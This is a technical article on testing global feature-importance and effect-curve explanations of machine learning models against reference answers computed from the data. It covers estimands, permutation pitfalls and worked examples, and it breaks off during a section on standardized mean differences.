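# Testing Global Explanations of Machine Learning Models Against Ground Truth From the Data

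## What a global explanation claims and what it can be checked against

A global explanation summarizes how a machine learning model behaves over a whole dataset. It may be a ranking of the model's inputs by importance, a curve that shows how predictions change along one input, or a set of rules that approximates the model. Analysts use these explanations to understand models that are too complex to read directly, and many also treat them as findings about the world the data came from. Testing an explanation for either use requires a reference answer, usually called the ground truth. This can be the model's behavior or the patterns in the data, and an explanation that matches one may not match the other.

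### Fitting a model, then explaining it

A trained model is a function that takes measurements of a case and returns a prediction. The measurements are called features, and the quantity to predict is called the outcome, or target. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses a running example of 270 patients, where the outcome is the presence or absence of heart disease and the 13 features include age, type of chest pain and the result of a thallium stress test. A learning algorithm searches for a function whose predictions are close to the recorded outcomes, and a loss function measures how far the predictions are from those outcomes.

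In a linear regression, that search produces a handful of coefficients, and one of them directly gives the relation between age and disease. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and no single number in it gives that relation. The analyst therefore takes a second step and runs an explanation method on the trained model without changing it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) calls this two-step routine the Explanation Pipeline.

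A local explanation concerns one prediction, for instance why the forest gives a particular 56-year-old patient a 66% probability of heart disease. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all the patients. Model-specific explanation methods use the internals of one kind of model, such as the splits in a tree. Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on a forest, a neural network or a model available only through a company's interface.

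### The main methods

Four of the common global, model-agnostic methods produce one importance score per feature. To compute permutation importance, the analyst measures a trained model's error on a set of records, shuffles one feature's values across those records, and runs the same model again. The rise in error is that feature's score. In the heart data, shuffling the number of major vessels visible under fluoroscopy raised the forest's classification error by about 87%, more than shuffling any other feature did.

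LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out", also measures a rise in error, but the analyst trains a new model without the feature. The new model can still use whatever information the other features share with the missing one. The method requires training an extra model for each feature.

Global SHAP is built from a local measure, the Shapley value, which is one feature's share of the gap between a single prediction and the average prediction. To compute it, the analyst adds the feature to every possible combination of the other features and averages the resulting changes in the prediction. Global SHAP is the average size of these shares over many records, ignoring their signs. The calculation does not use the recorded outcomes, as Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, so a feature can score highly in a model that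 predicts badly.

SAGE applies the same kind of division to the model's predictive performance over the dataset, measured as its improvement over a constant average prediction. This calculation does use the outcomes. It also gives one number per feature, which can be negative if the feature makes predictions worse.

These scores can disagree. Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist who trains a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 731 days of records with 12 features. The forest explains about 90% of the variance in the test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both rank temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the top six features, but in different orders. Both calculations are correct, but the two methods define importance differently.

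Effect curves show the shape of a relationship, which an importance score leaves out. To compute a partial dependence curve, the analyst sets one feature to the same value in every record, leaves the other features unchanged, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this over a range of values. The method's weakness is that it can create unrealistic records. Maximum heart rate falls with age in the heart data, so setting everyone's age to 70 produces 70-year-olds with the maximum heart rates of much younger people.

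Accumulated local effects (ALE) were designed for that situation. The analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals. For each interval, the analyst uses only the records that fall inside it and averages the change in prediction when the feature moves from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge. Adding up these averages along the range gives the curve.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) describes surrogate rules. The analyst trains a second, readable model, such as a small decision tree, to reproduce the complex model's predictions. This produces a set of if-then rules, each with a predicted value.

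### How researchers read the results

All of these outputs are primarily descriptions of a model. Wang and colleagues wanted to count how often business researchers read them as something more. They looked for studies that made substantive use of SHAP or of LIME, a local method that fits a small linear model to the complex model's predictions around one record. A search of the Web of Science index returned over a thousand papers published between 2017 and January 2026, to which they added working papers from the repository SSRN. They screened these by hand until they had 150 suitable papers. A second search, limited to three lists of leading journals, produced 56. Removing duplicates left 181 papers.

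A paper counted as making a data-level inference if it moved from claims about the model to claims about the data, even if it claimed only association. For example, "this feature raises the predicted probability of churn" is a statement about a model, while "this feature raises churn" is a statement about customers. Human coders and the language model GPT-5.2 both labelled the papers, and the team re-examined every disagreement before choosing a final label.

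By this count, 42.5% of the papers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data. The share in the leading journals was 16.1% (nine of 56 papers), which implies roughly 54% among the other 125. For example, Park and Kim (2024) took SHAP explanations as indicators of which smartphone features customers prefer. In another example, Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda (2023) argued that SHAP explanations reveal the drivers of hotel guests' satisfaction and based advice to managers on them.

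The 42.5% is better treated as evidence that the practice is common than as an estimate for the whole field, because the first search ended at a round number of papers and the review describes no random sampling. The written criteria for misuse also require a severity level of 4, but the scale printed in the instructions to GPT-5.2 stops at 3, so an outsider could not reproduce the machine labels exactly. Human adjudication decided the final labels, which limits the effect of this mismatch.

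More importantly, the review counted readings but did not check whether the conclusions were false. A ranking of smartphone features taken from a model may well match what customers want. In simulations by the same researchers, explanations were often close to the truth on average and sometimes far from it. Other researchers disagree about how far explanations can support conclusions about the data. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists reading explanations as claims about the data among the common misinterpretations of the usual "interventional" form of SHAP. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) that some explanation methods can support conclusions about the world, provided the analyst starts from a precise question about the data and accounts for the error along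 the way.

### From the data-generating process to the explanation

That error can enter at several points, because an explanation sits at the end of a chain:

data-generating process → full dataset → training sample → fitted model → explanation

The data-generating process is the mechanism, or probability distribution, that produces features and outcomes. The full dataset is all the available records from that process. The training sample is the part of those records that the learning algorithm uses.

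A global explanation can mislead because of problems that exist in the data before any modelling. In the heart data, the partial dependence curve for age falls between 30 and 43, as if the risk of heart disease declined with age. Wright and colleagues give two reasons. The dataset has few patients under 40 or over 70, so the curve is unreliable there. The younger patients in the study also had heart disease more often than young people in general do, most likely because of how patients entered the study. No improvement in the model or the explanation method would remove this second problem, because a curve that describes all 270 records correctly could still mislead about the population.

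Wright and colleagues trained their forest on 80% of the patients and computed the explanations on the rest, so each curve and score is based on about 54 people. A different split would have given somewhat different results by chance.

The learning algorithm then turns the sample into a model, which can miss the true relationship. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) separates this error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging models trained on many fresh samples, for example because the algorithm can only fit straight lines. Variance is how much the individual models scatter around that average. For example, a decision tree may give a feature zero importance simply because it never split on that feature, while a tree grown on a slightly different sample may use it.

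A poor fit also causes errors in the importance scores. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that the error in LOCO and SAGE estimates depends on how far the fitted models fall short of the best possible ones. For SAGE, the shortfalls add up over all subsets of features, and the proof also assumes a limit on how strongly the features depend on one another.

Finally, computing the explanation can introduce error. Partial dependence and permutation importance are averages over a finite number of records and shuffles, so they have Monte Carlo error. Using more records or shuffles reduces this error but does not prevent extrapolation, which is the use of the model on combinations of values absent from its training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that permutation methods can be highly misleading when features depend on one another, because shuffling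 one of them produces such combinations.

Measuring the total error requires a fixed target, which statisticians call the estimand, the exact population quantity that an estimate aims at. Molnar and colleagues define one by applying partial dependence or permutation importance to the true relationship between features and outcome instead of to the fitted model. Researchers don't know this relationship in real applications, but in a simulation they specify it themselves, so they can compare the estimate with the estimand.

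Freiesleben and colleagues show how to estimate the errors in a global explanation without ground truth. Their imaginary researcher, Laura, wants to know how pupils' expected mathematics grades vary with their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20. She trains a neural network on real school records and plots the relationship as a curve with two sets of confidence bands. The first set covers the error from computing the curve with finite data, and the second also covers variation between trained models. The bands are narrow between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17. Outside that range, where there are few pupils, they are much wider, mostly because of variation between models. The second set is valid only if the learning algorithm is right on average over possible training sets, an assumption that Freiesleben and colleagues call strong and untestable.

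### Fidelity and data consistency

A global explanation can be checked against the fitted model or against the data. Fidelity is agreement with the model, while data consistency is agreement with the patterns in the full dataset or in the process that generated it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real datasets to argue that neither of two ways of computing Shapley values is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants an explanation that is true to the model or one that is true to the data.

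An auditor checking whether a credit model relies on a forbidden feature needs fidelity, because the audit should reveal odd behaviour even if nothing in the data corresponds to it. A scientist studying a disease needs data consistency and isn't interested in the model's quirks. Freiesleben and colleagues call these goals model audit and scientific inference, and blame much of the dispute over explanation methods on confusion between them.

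In an example from Ewald and colleagues, an explanation is right about the model but wrong about the data. They simulated 10,000 records in which one feature, x₂, is an almost exact copy of another, x₁, and neither is related to the outcome. A linear model with interactions, trained on 70% of the records, explained 99.7% of the variance in the rest, but it contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. This term is practically zero while the two features match. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match, so the term adds noise to the predictions, and permutation importance rates both features as relevant. That rating correctly describes the model, which does contain those coefficients, but it is false as a claim about what is related to the outcome.

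A model can explain 99.7% of the variance and still have two irrelevant features in its formula. In this account, a reference taken from the data therefore tests data consistency, however accurate the model is. Such comparisons are often treated as tests of fidelity instead. The research centre DFKI, for example, maintains an online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, which lists comparison with the known rationale of a synthetic dataset under fidelity, on the stated assumption that accurate predictions imply agreement with the intended rationale.

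An expert also cannot verify an explanation by judging whether it makes sense. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations, notes that an unexpected result may come from a faulty explanation method or a flawed model, and that people cannot reliably tell which. A sensible-looking result is no more reliable, since a faulty method can produce a plausible explanation of a flawed model.

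Data consistency is a weaker property than causal truth. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl give the example of a model that predicts tomorrow's weather from whether the ground is wet today. Wet ground is informative, so an explanation that ranks it highly agrees with the data, even though wetting the ground would not change tomorrow's weather.

### Scoring agreement

Test sets include the right answers for predictions but not for explanations, so researchers must first build a reference to check explanations against. They have done this using mathematical definitions, the statistics of complete datasets, simulations, models with known rules, and comparisons among equally accurate models. Scoring an explanation against the reference is then fairly simple. Most studies of feature importance compare two rankings, as in the following example with invented ranks for five features.

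| Feature | Reference | Explanation P | Explanation Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Blood pressure | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cholesterol | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Chest pain | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum heart rate | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Spearman rank correlation, which Wang and colleagues use in their simulations, starts from the difference d between a feature's two ranks. For n features without ties it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

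Identical rankings score 1, exactly reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The differences are 0, 0, 2, −1 and −1 for explanation P, and 2, −1, −1, 0 and 0 for explanation Q. The squares add up to 6 in both cases, so both explanations score 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-ranked features that two lists share. With k = 3, the reference list is age, blood pressure and cholesterol. P has chest pain instead of cholesterol, so its overlap is 2/3, while Q has all three and scores 1. With k = 1, P scores 1 because its top feature is age, as in the reference list, and Q scores 0 because its top feature is blood pressure. Two explanations with the same Spearman correlation can therefore differ greatly in usefulness to someone who will act only on the top feature. Some studies instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared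 features by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined. For P at k = 3, that is 2/4, or 0.5.

With few features, both scores can be high by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five features, 14 reach a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7, so a random ranking does as well as P or Q about 12% of the time. A random choice of three features out of five has an expected overlap of 0.6, close to P's 2/3. Ranks also omit the size of the differences. Swapping two features with nearly equal importance lowers the correlation as much as swapping a strong feature with a weak one next to it in the order. The usual score for effect curves, which involve no ranking, is the average squared distance between the estimated curve and the reference curve.

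*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applies scores of this kind to a "glass-box" model, whose exact global importances can be read directly from the model. It uses Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of features two rankings put in the same order. KernelSHAP, a model-agnostic method for estimating Shapley values, reached a τ of 0.724 against the exact importances with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and its top ten features had a Jaccard index of 0.45 with the true top ten, or about six features in common. These scores measure fidelity to the model, because the reference importances came from it, and even a τ of 1 would not show that the model had learned the right pattern from the survey.

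## Theory: what the correct importance of a feature is

Computing rank correlations and top-k overlaps requires a reference list of feature importances. A researcher who knows the data-generating process exactly can calculate this list from it, without training a model or drawing a sample. But the researcher must also choose among several reasonable definitions of "importance". Each definition is a different estimand, and they can rank the features differently on the same data.

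### Four definitions built on predictive value

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, compare pretrained networks for tabular data with older learning algorithms. The comparison requires knowing the correct importance of each feature, which they define in four ways, all based on the predictive value of a set of features.

Take a set S of features and consider the best possible prediction rule that uses only those features. "Best possible" means the lowest average error over the whole population, whether or not any real algorithm would find the rule. Call that error R(S), and let R(∅) be the error of the best constant prediction. The predictive value of S is

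v(S) = R(∅) − R(S),

which is the fall in the best achievable error when S is known. Under squared error, the best rule predicts the average outcome among cases with the same values of S, and v(S) equals the variance of those averages, Var(E[Y | S]). If the features in S reveal nothing about the average outcome, every case gets the same prediction and v(S) is zero.

For a feature j among p features, the four estimands are:

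- Structural importance: 1 if the best rule using all the features cannot be written without j, and 0 if it can.
- Marginal importance: v({j}), the value of j on its own.
- Conditional importance: v(all features) − v(all features except j), the value that j adds when everything else is already known.
- Shapley importance: the sum, over every set S that excludes j, of |S|!(p − |S| − 1)!/p! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

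If features are added one at a time in a random order, the factorial weight in the last formula is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j. Shapley importance is therefore the average gain from adding j over all possible orders.

An invented example shows how much the choice of importance measure matters. Let Y = A + 0.5B + noise, where A and B are independent with variance 1, and let A′ be a near-copy of A that has a correlation of 0.95 with it but is not in the formula. Conditional importance is 0.25 for B, about 0.10 for A, because A′ can replace most of it, and 0 for A′. Shapley importance is about 0.55 for A, 0.45 for A′ and 0.25 for B. B therefore ranks first by conditional importance but last by Shapley importance. A method that recovered the conditional ranking perfectly would have a Spearman correlation of −0.5 with the Shapley ranking, so an evaluator who used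 the wrong reference would reject a correct method.

### A product and a proxy

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen illustrate the differences with an outcome that is a product of two features, Y = ZW + noise, where Z and W are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst also has a third feature, Q, a proxy for Z that has correlation ρ with Z but does not appear in the formula. With ρ = 0.8, the predictive values are as follows.

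| Known features | Best prediction of Y | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None, or any one feature | 0 | 0 |
| Z and Q | 0 | 0 |
| W and Q | 0.8QW | 0.64 |
| Z and W | ZW | 1 |
| Z, W and Q | ZW | 1 |

Knowing Z alone doesn't help predict the product, because W is as likely to be positive as negative and the product averages zero whatever Z is. The same argument applies to W alone, Q alone, and Z with Q. When W and Q are known, the best guess for Z is 0.8Q, so the best prediction of the product is 0.8QW. QW is the product of two independent standard normal variables and has variance 1, so the variance of this prediction is 0.8² = 0.64.

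Structural importance is 1 for Z and W and 0 for Q, because the best rule is ZW. Marginal importance is 0 for all three. Conditional importance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 for Z, which Q can partly replace; 1 − 0 = 1 for W, which nothing can replace; and 1 − 1 = 0 for Q.

For Shapley importance, the features can be added in six orders. Each row below gives the gain in v when each feature is added.

| Order of arrival | Gain from Z | Gain from W | Gain from Q |
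|---|---|---|---|
| Z, W, Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z, Q, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W, Z, Q | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W, Q, Z | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Q, Z, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q, W, Z | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

The unrounded averages add up to 1, which is the predictive value of all three features together. Q's 0.11 comes from a single order, in which Q is added after W and before Z and improves the prediction.

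### Whether a proxy deserves credit

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose a "minimal axiom" that a feature's importance should be zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known. Conditional importance satisfies this under standard assumptions about the noise, while marginal and Shapley importance do not. In their demonstration, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome is a multiple of the first one only. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 10,000 records, repeated this 100 times, and found that SAGE gave the second feature a non-zero score. This is consistent with the Shapley formula. The second feature alone explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance and adds nothing after the first, so its Shapley share is the average of 36% and zero,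 or 18%.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues think that sharing credit with a proxy can lead to false discoveries, while Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not consider it an error. Both accept the arithmetic, and the right choice depends on what the analyst will do with the answer. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. Marginal importance is relevant if she wants to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, or if she is looking for a cheap substitute test. She needs conditional importance if she is deciding whether one more measurement is worth its cost. Shapley importance suits an analyst who has several overlapping measurements of the same thing and wants to divide the credit among them. It is hard to justify using it as evidence that a particular feature belongs in the formula for Y.

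Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman object that conditional importance understates features that are correlated with others, and they proposed dividing it by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In the product example that part is 0.36 for Z, so the corrected score is 0.36/0.36 = 1, the same as for W. Reyero Lobo and colleagues question whether the correction is always desirable. The number of rooms and the floor area overlap as predictors of house prices, for example, so an analyst interested in unique contributions may want both to score lower.

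A feature's correct importance also depends on the loss function. Squared error measures only how well a model predicts the average outcome, so a feature that changes the spread of the outcome without changing its average has no importance under any of the four definitions. That feature would have importance with cross-entropy, which scores the whole predicted probability distribution.

### Matching methods to estimands

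An explanation method can be fairly tested only against the estimand it approximates. The simplest case is LOCO, which approximates conditional importance by retraining the model without feature j and measuring the rise in error. It uses fitted models where the definition uses the best possible ones. The matching method for marginal importance trains a model on feature j alone and compares its error with that of a constant prediction. Some authors call this LOCI ("leave one covariate in").

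SAGE has two versions, and only conditional SAGE targets Shapley importance. Conditional SAGE averages the full model's predictions over the missing features, drawing their values from their distribution given the known features, so it doesn't need to train a new model for each subset. This works because averaging the best rule for all the features in this way gives exactly the best rule for the subset. Marginal SAGE draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, which is much easier to compute but leads to a different quantity when the features are dependent. Despite its name, marginal SAGE does not estimate marginal importance.

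Global SHAP matches none of the four, since its calculation makes no use of the recorded outcomes.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen state the conditions for each method to reach its target under squared-error loss. LOCO requires both the full and reduced models to converge to the best possible rules for their feature sets. That is, the population average of the squared gap between each model's predictions and the ideal ones must shrink to zero as the training sample grows. The single-feature method requires the same of its two fits. Conditional SAGE requires only the full model to converge, but the analyst also needs the correct distribution of the missing features. Researchers can write down that distribution in a simulation but must estimate it with real data.

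Conditional permutation importance keeps the trained model and replaces a feature's values with new ones drawn from its distribution given the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for the ideal model and squared error, half of this score equals the estimand of LOCO, though the two methods look quite different. In the product example, Z has variance 0.36 given Q, so the squared difference between its old and new values averages twice that, or 0.72. Multiplying by W², which averages 1, leaves 0.72, and half of that is 0.36, which matches the value found above.

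The methods still behave differently on finite data. In experiments by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, methods that retrain the model gave more variable scores than those that reuse it. Conditional permutation also has a property they call double robustness, which means it can identify an irrelevant feature if either the predictive model or the model of the feature's distribution is correct.

### Two sources of error

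A score computed from data can miss its estimand for two reasons. Let ψ be the true importance, φ the importance that the fitted models would show if the analyst could evaluate them on the whole population, and φ̂ the number she actually computes. Then

ψ − φ̂ = (ψ − φ) + (φ − φ̂).

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call the first bracket model error and the second estimation error. Model error covers every difference between the fitted models and the best possible ones, including those caused by the limits of the algorithm and by chance variation in a finite training sample. Estimation error comes from using a finite set of test records and from numerical shortcuts, such as sampling some of the orders in a Shapley calculation instead of using them all.

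A linear regression without interaction terms is an extreme case of model error. For Y = ZW, neither Z nor W is correlated with the outcome, so with unlimited data the regression predicts a constant. LOCO then gives 0 for all three features, however many test records are used, although the correct values are 0.36, 1 and 0.

Less obvious model errors come from how the analyst runs the method. To save computing time, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose each algorithm's settings once, with all the features present, and kept them for the reduced models. Settings that suit boosted trees with 50 features can make them overfit badly with one. The single-feature model may then predict worse than a constant, which produces a negative importance score even though the estimand cannot be negative. Their simulations measure only the total error, not how much came from each source.

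### Why shuffling has no clean target

The pairings above leave out permutation importance. Calculating it requires predictions for rows that combine one case's value of a feature with another case's values of all the other features. When features depend on one another, some of those rows could never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; later expanded with Siyu Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

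The best possible rule is the average outcome among cases with given feature values, and there is no average for cases that don't exist. The data therefore leave the rule undefined on impossible rows. Suppose that x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, both with variance 1, and that y = x₁ + noise. For any number c, the rule

f(x) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

makes perfect use of the data, because the bracket is zero in every real row. After x₂ is shuffled, the bracket has variance 2, and the permutation importance of x₂ is 2c². It can be 0, or 2, or 200, depending on a number that no quantity of data could determine. The convergence conditions for LOCO and SAGE don't help here either, since they concern average error over rows that do occur.

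If features are correlated but every combination is possible, the target exists. In the product example, shuffling either Z or W in the ideal rule ZW raises the squared error by 2, and shuffling Q changes nothing. These numbers are the same whatever the correlation between Z and Q. They measure how much the formula relies on a feature, regardless of whether another feature could replace it, so they equal none of the four estimands. The target is hard to estimate, however, because shuffling produces combinations of features that are rare or absent in real training data.

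Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the consequences with a linear outcome and ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The features x₁ to x₅ all had a coefficient of 1, and x₉ had a coefficient of 1.2. When all the features were independent, permutation importance gave the correct order for random forests, neural networks and linear regressions trained on 2,000 records. They then generated x₁ and x₂ with a correlation parameter of 0.9 and kept the same formula for the outcome. The forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and frequently above x₉ as well, while the linear regressions kept the correct order. Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected score for a least-squares fit is proportional to the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, so it doesn't depend on correlation. The distortion requires both dependent features and a flexible model, a common combination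 in practice.

To see where the extra importance comes from, they trained forests on 200 records with y = x₁ + noise and an irrelevant x₂ that was strongly correlated with x₁. Plotted against each other, the two features form a diagonal band, while the shuffled points fill the entire square. Inside the band, the forest had learned that only x₁ matters. In the empty corners, a tree can only return an average of records from one end of the band, and which end depends on whether it split on x₁ or x₂. The predictions there vary with x₂, so shuffling x₂ appears to reduce accuracy. Neural networks trained on different samples disagreed widely in the corners, which also added to the measured importance. In a related experiment, more data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

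Hooker and Mentch recommend avoiding the empty regions and compare four ways to do so. In the first, the analyst keeps the model and redraws the feature from its distribution given the other features. In the other three, the analyst retrains the model after dropping the feature, shuffling it, or redrawing it from that conditional distribution. Shuffling before retraining makes the feature useless but keeps the number of inputs the same, which makes the original and retrained models easier to compare statistically. Hooker and Mentch prove that for linear regression all four scores agree in large samples, apart from a constant factor.

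These remedies also measure something different, close to conditional importance, so they all lower the scores of x₁ and x₂ as the two become more correlated. An analyst who adopts them may find that a strong pair of features ranks lower, and Hooker and Mentch suggest checking for this by removing such pairs together. In data on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked high on a random forest's built-in permutation score but low when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it and retrained the model. Temperature may well matter for cycling and still be easy to replace with other features.

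In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) still consider unrestricted shuffling flawed because of extrapolation. They propose a restricted form of the ALE calculation and two versions of permutation importance, one conditional and one based on knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the dependence among the real ones.

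### What a non-zero score permits one to infer

Many analysts don't need a ranking and only want to know whether a feature is associated with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues worked out which conclusions each method supports. They distinguish a feature that is informative on its own from one that is informative given the other features. Neither property implies the other, so they argue that no single score can test for both.

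| Method | What a non-zero score shows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Informative on its own | Feature independent of the others, given the outcome |
| Single-feature model (LOCI) | Informative on its own | Best possible models |
| LOCO | Informative given all other features | Best possible models |
| Conditional permutation importance | Informative given all other features | Correct conditional distribution |
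| Conditional SAGE | Informative given some set of other features | Best possible model |
| Marginal SAGE | No clear guidance | |

For both kinds of permutation importance, a non-zero score can be valid evidence even if the model is bad. For the conditional kind, this is true even when the feature depends on the others. If a feature adds no information about the outcome once the others are known, replacing it with a fresh draw from its conditional distribution leaves the joint distribution of features and outcome unchanged, so the average error of any model, good or bad, stays the same. A zero score is weaker evidence for every method in the table, since a poor model may have missed a real association. Ewald and colleagues can draw firm conclusions from zero scores only for models that are optimal under cross-entropy, and for permutation importance they also need the features to be independent.

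Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute the first row. They apply permutation importance to the ideal model instead of a fitted one, and assume that the noise is independent of the features. The score then equals the average squared change in the ideal prediction from shuffling the feature, which is zero exactly when the ideal rule doesn't use the feature. So permutation importance detects features that are informative given the others, although its size differs from conditional importance. A feature that is only correlated with a relevant one gets zero. If the outcome is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coin flips, each flip alone is independent of the outcome, but both get a positive score. Ewald and colleagues link a zero score to independence from the outcome, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the assumptions behind this link also imply conditional independence, so it can't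 be used to choose between the two readings.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They simulated 5,000 records with ten correlated features and trained gradient-boosted trees. Conditional SAGE and the two single-feature measures gave an irrelevant feature a non-zero score, while permutation importance did not. In the bicycle data, permutation importance gave a score of zero to the year, which they argue adds nothing. The year's correct importance is unknown, so their follow-up test is more convincing. They added an artificial feature that was correlated with the real ones but irrelevant by construction, and reached the same conclusion.

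This result is consistent with the linear model from Ewald and colleagues, in which permutation importance flagged two irrelevant features, because that model contained a term that the ideal model lacks. The term was 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, where x₂ copied x₁ with an error of only about 0.001. On real rows it adds roughly 0.0000001 to the squared error, so removing it in training would have improved the fit very little. On shuffled rows it adds about 0.26, some 25 times the model's entire test error of 0.0103. A large enough sample would eliminate the term, but by the usual formula for the standard error of a regression coefficient, estimating those coefficients to within 0.01 would take about 100 million records, and the model had 7,000. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are right about the population target, and Ewald and colleagues are right to warn against relying on it when features are nearly identical.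 With exact copies the theory itself fails, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude that case by assumption.

They also note that permutation importance computed from a fitted model is not guaranteed in general to converge to its target, although other researchers have proved convergence for random forests under some conditions. They know of no fully valid significance test for it, and simple t-tests produce too many false positives when features are highly correlated.

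Reyero Lobo and colleagues' correction is only partly right about marginal SAGE. Ewald and colleagues had linked a single feature's marginal SAGE value, before any averaging over orders, to whether the feature is informative on its own, provided that the features are independent. They left the full marginal SAGE score for future work. Reyero Lobo and colleagues claim that both quantities are zero exactly when the feature adds nothing given the others. Their proof shows that an irrelevant feature gets zero, because averaging over a feature that the ideal rule ignores cannot change a prediction. It doesn't show that a feature that gets zero is irrelevant, and the product example is a counterexample for the single-feature value. Averaging ZW over W gives zero whatever Z is, so Z's value is 0 even though Z is indispensable. The full marginal SAGE scores in that example are reasonable, at 0.5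 for Z, 0.5 for W and 0 for Q.

The full score can also fail. Let Y = x₂ − 0.5x₁ + noise, where the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The feature x₁ is a suppressor variable. It is uncorrelated with Y but improves the prediction by correcting x₂. Its conditional importance is 0.19, a quarter of the variance that the two features explain together. Its marginal SAGE score is β₁² + ρβ₁β₂ = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, where β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients and ρ is the correlation between the features. So for an ideal model, a non-zero marginal SAGE score shows that a feature adds information, but a feature with a score of zero may still add information.

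## Real data: reference answers computed from the full dataset

In the product example, the correct importance of each feature followed from a known formula. No such formula is known for heart disease or bicycle rentals, but a pattern calculated directly from all the records, without a model, can serve as ground truth from the data. This takes little computation and tests explanations on the real problem instead of an artificial one. However, the analyst must decide in advance which kind of pattern to compute, and a poor choice can make a correct explanation fail the test.

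### The procedure

The test has six steps.

1. Choose a type of pattern and write down its formula. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, argues that this definition has to come first, since nobody can tell whether an estimate is wrong without knowing what it estimates.
2. Compute the pattern on every available record, using the recorded outcomes and no model.
3. Train the model on its training sample and compute the explanation.
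4. Put the pattern and the explanation in the same form.
5. Score their agreement, for example with Spearman correlation or top-k overlap.
6. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the records, with replacement, and recompute the score. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. Statisticians call this the bootstrap.

The fourth step depends on the type of pattern.

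| Pattern | Reference from the records | Explanation | Common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Difference in a feature's average between outcome groups | Permutation importance, global SHAP | Ranking |
| Shape of an effect | Average outcome in each interval of a feature | Partial dependence, ALE | Curve over the same intervals |
| Rules | Conditions that usually occur with one outcome | Surrogate rules | Set of records that each rule covers |

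Even when a reference answer and an explanation take the same form, they may measure different things. The share of 70-year-olds with heart disease reflects everything that differs between old and young patients, including their maximum heart rates, while partial dependence changes only age. The two curves estimate the same quantity only if age is independent of the other features.

In the last step, the analyst can either keep the trained model or train a new one on each redrawn dataset. Retraining adds the variation between models, which Ghidini treats as a separate problem to settle before explaining anything.

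When the model is trained on records that are also used to compute the reference, a chance association in those records can affect both and make them agree more than they should. The bootstrap doesn't remove this bias. A simple check is to compute a second reference from records outside the training sample.

### Mean differences on the Titanic and diabetes data

Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2025), in *Does the Model Say What the Data Says?*, carried out most of this procedure for outcomes with two classes. Their reference is the standardized mean difference, which measures how far apart the two outcome groups are on one feature:

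Δ = (m₁ − m₀) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2).

Here m₁ and m₀ are the feature's averages in the two groups, s₁ and s₀ are its standard deviations, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of records. Dividing by s removes the units, so the analyst can compare a ticket fare with an age. The analyst then ranks the features by the absolute value of Δ.

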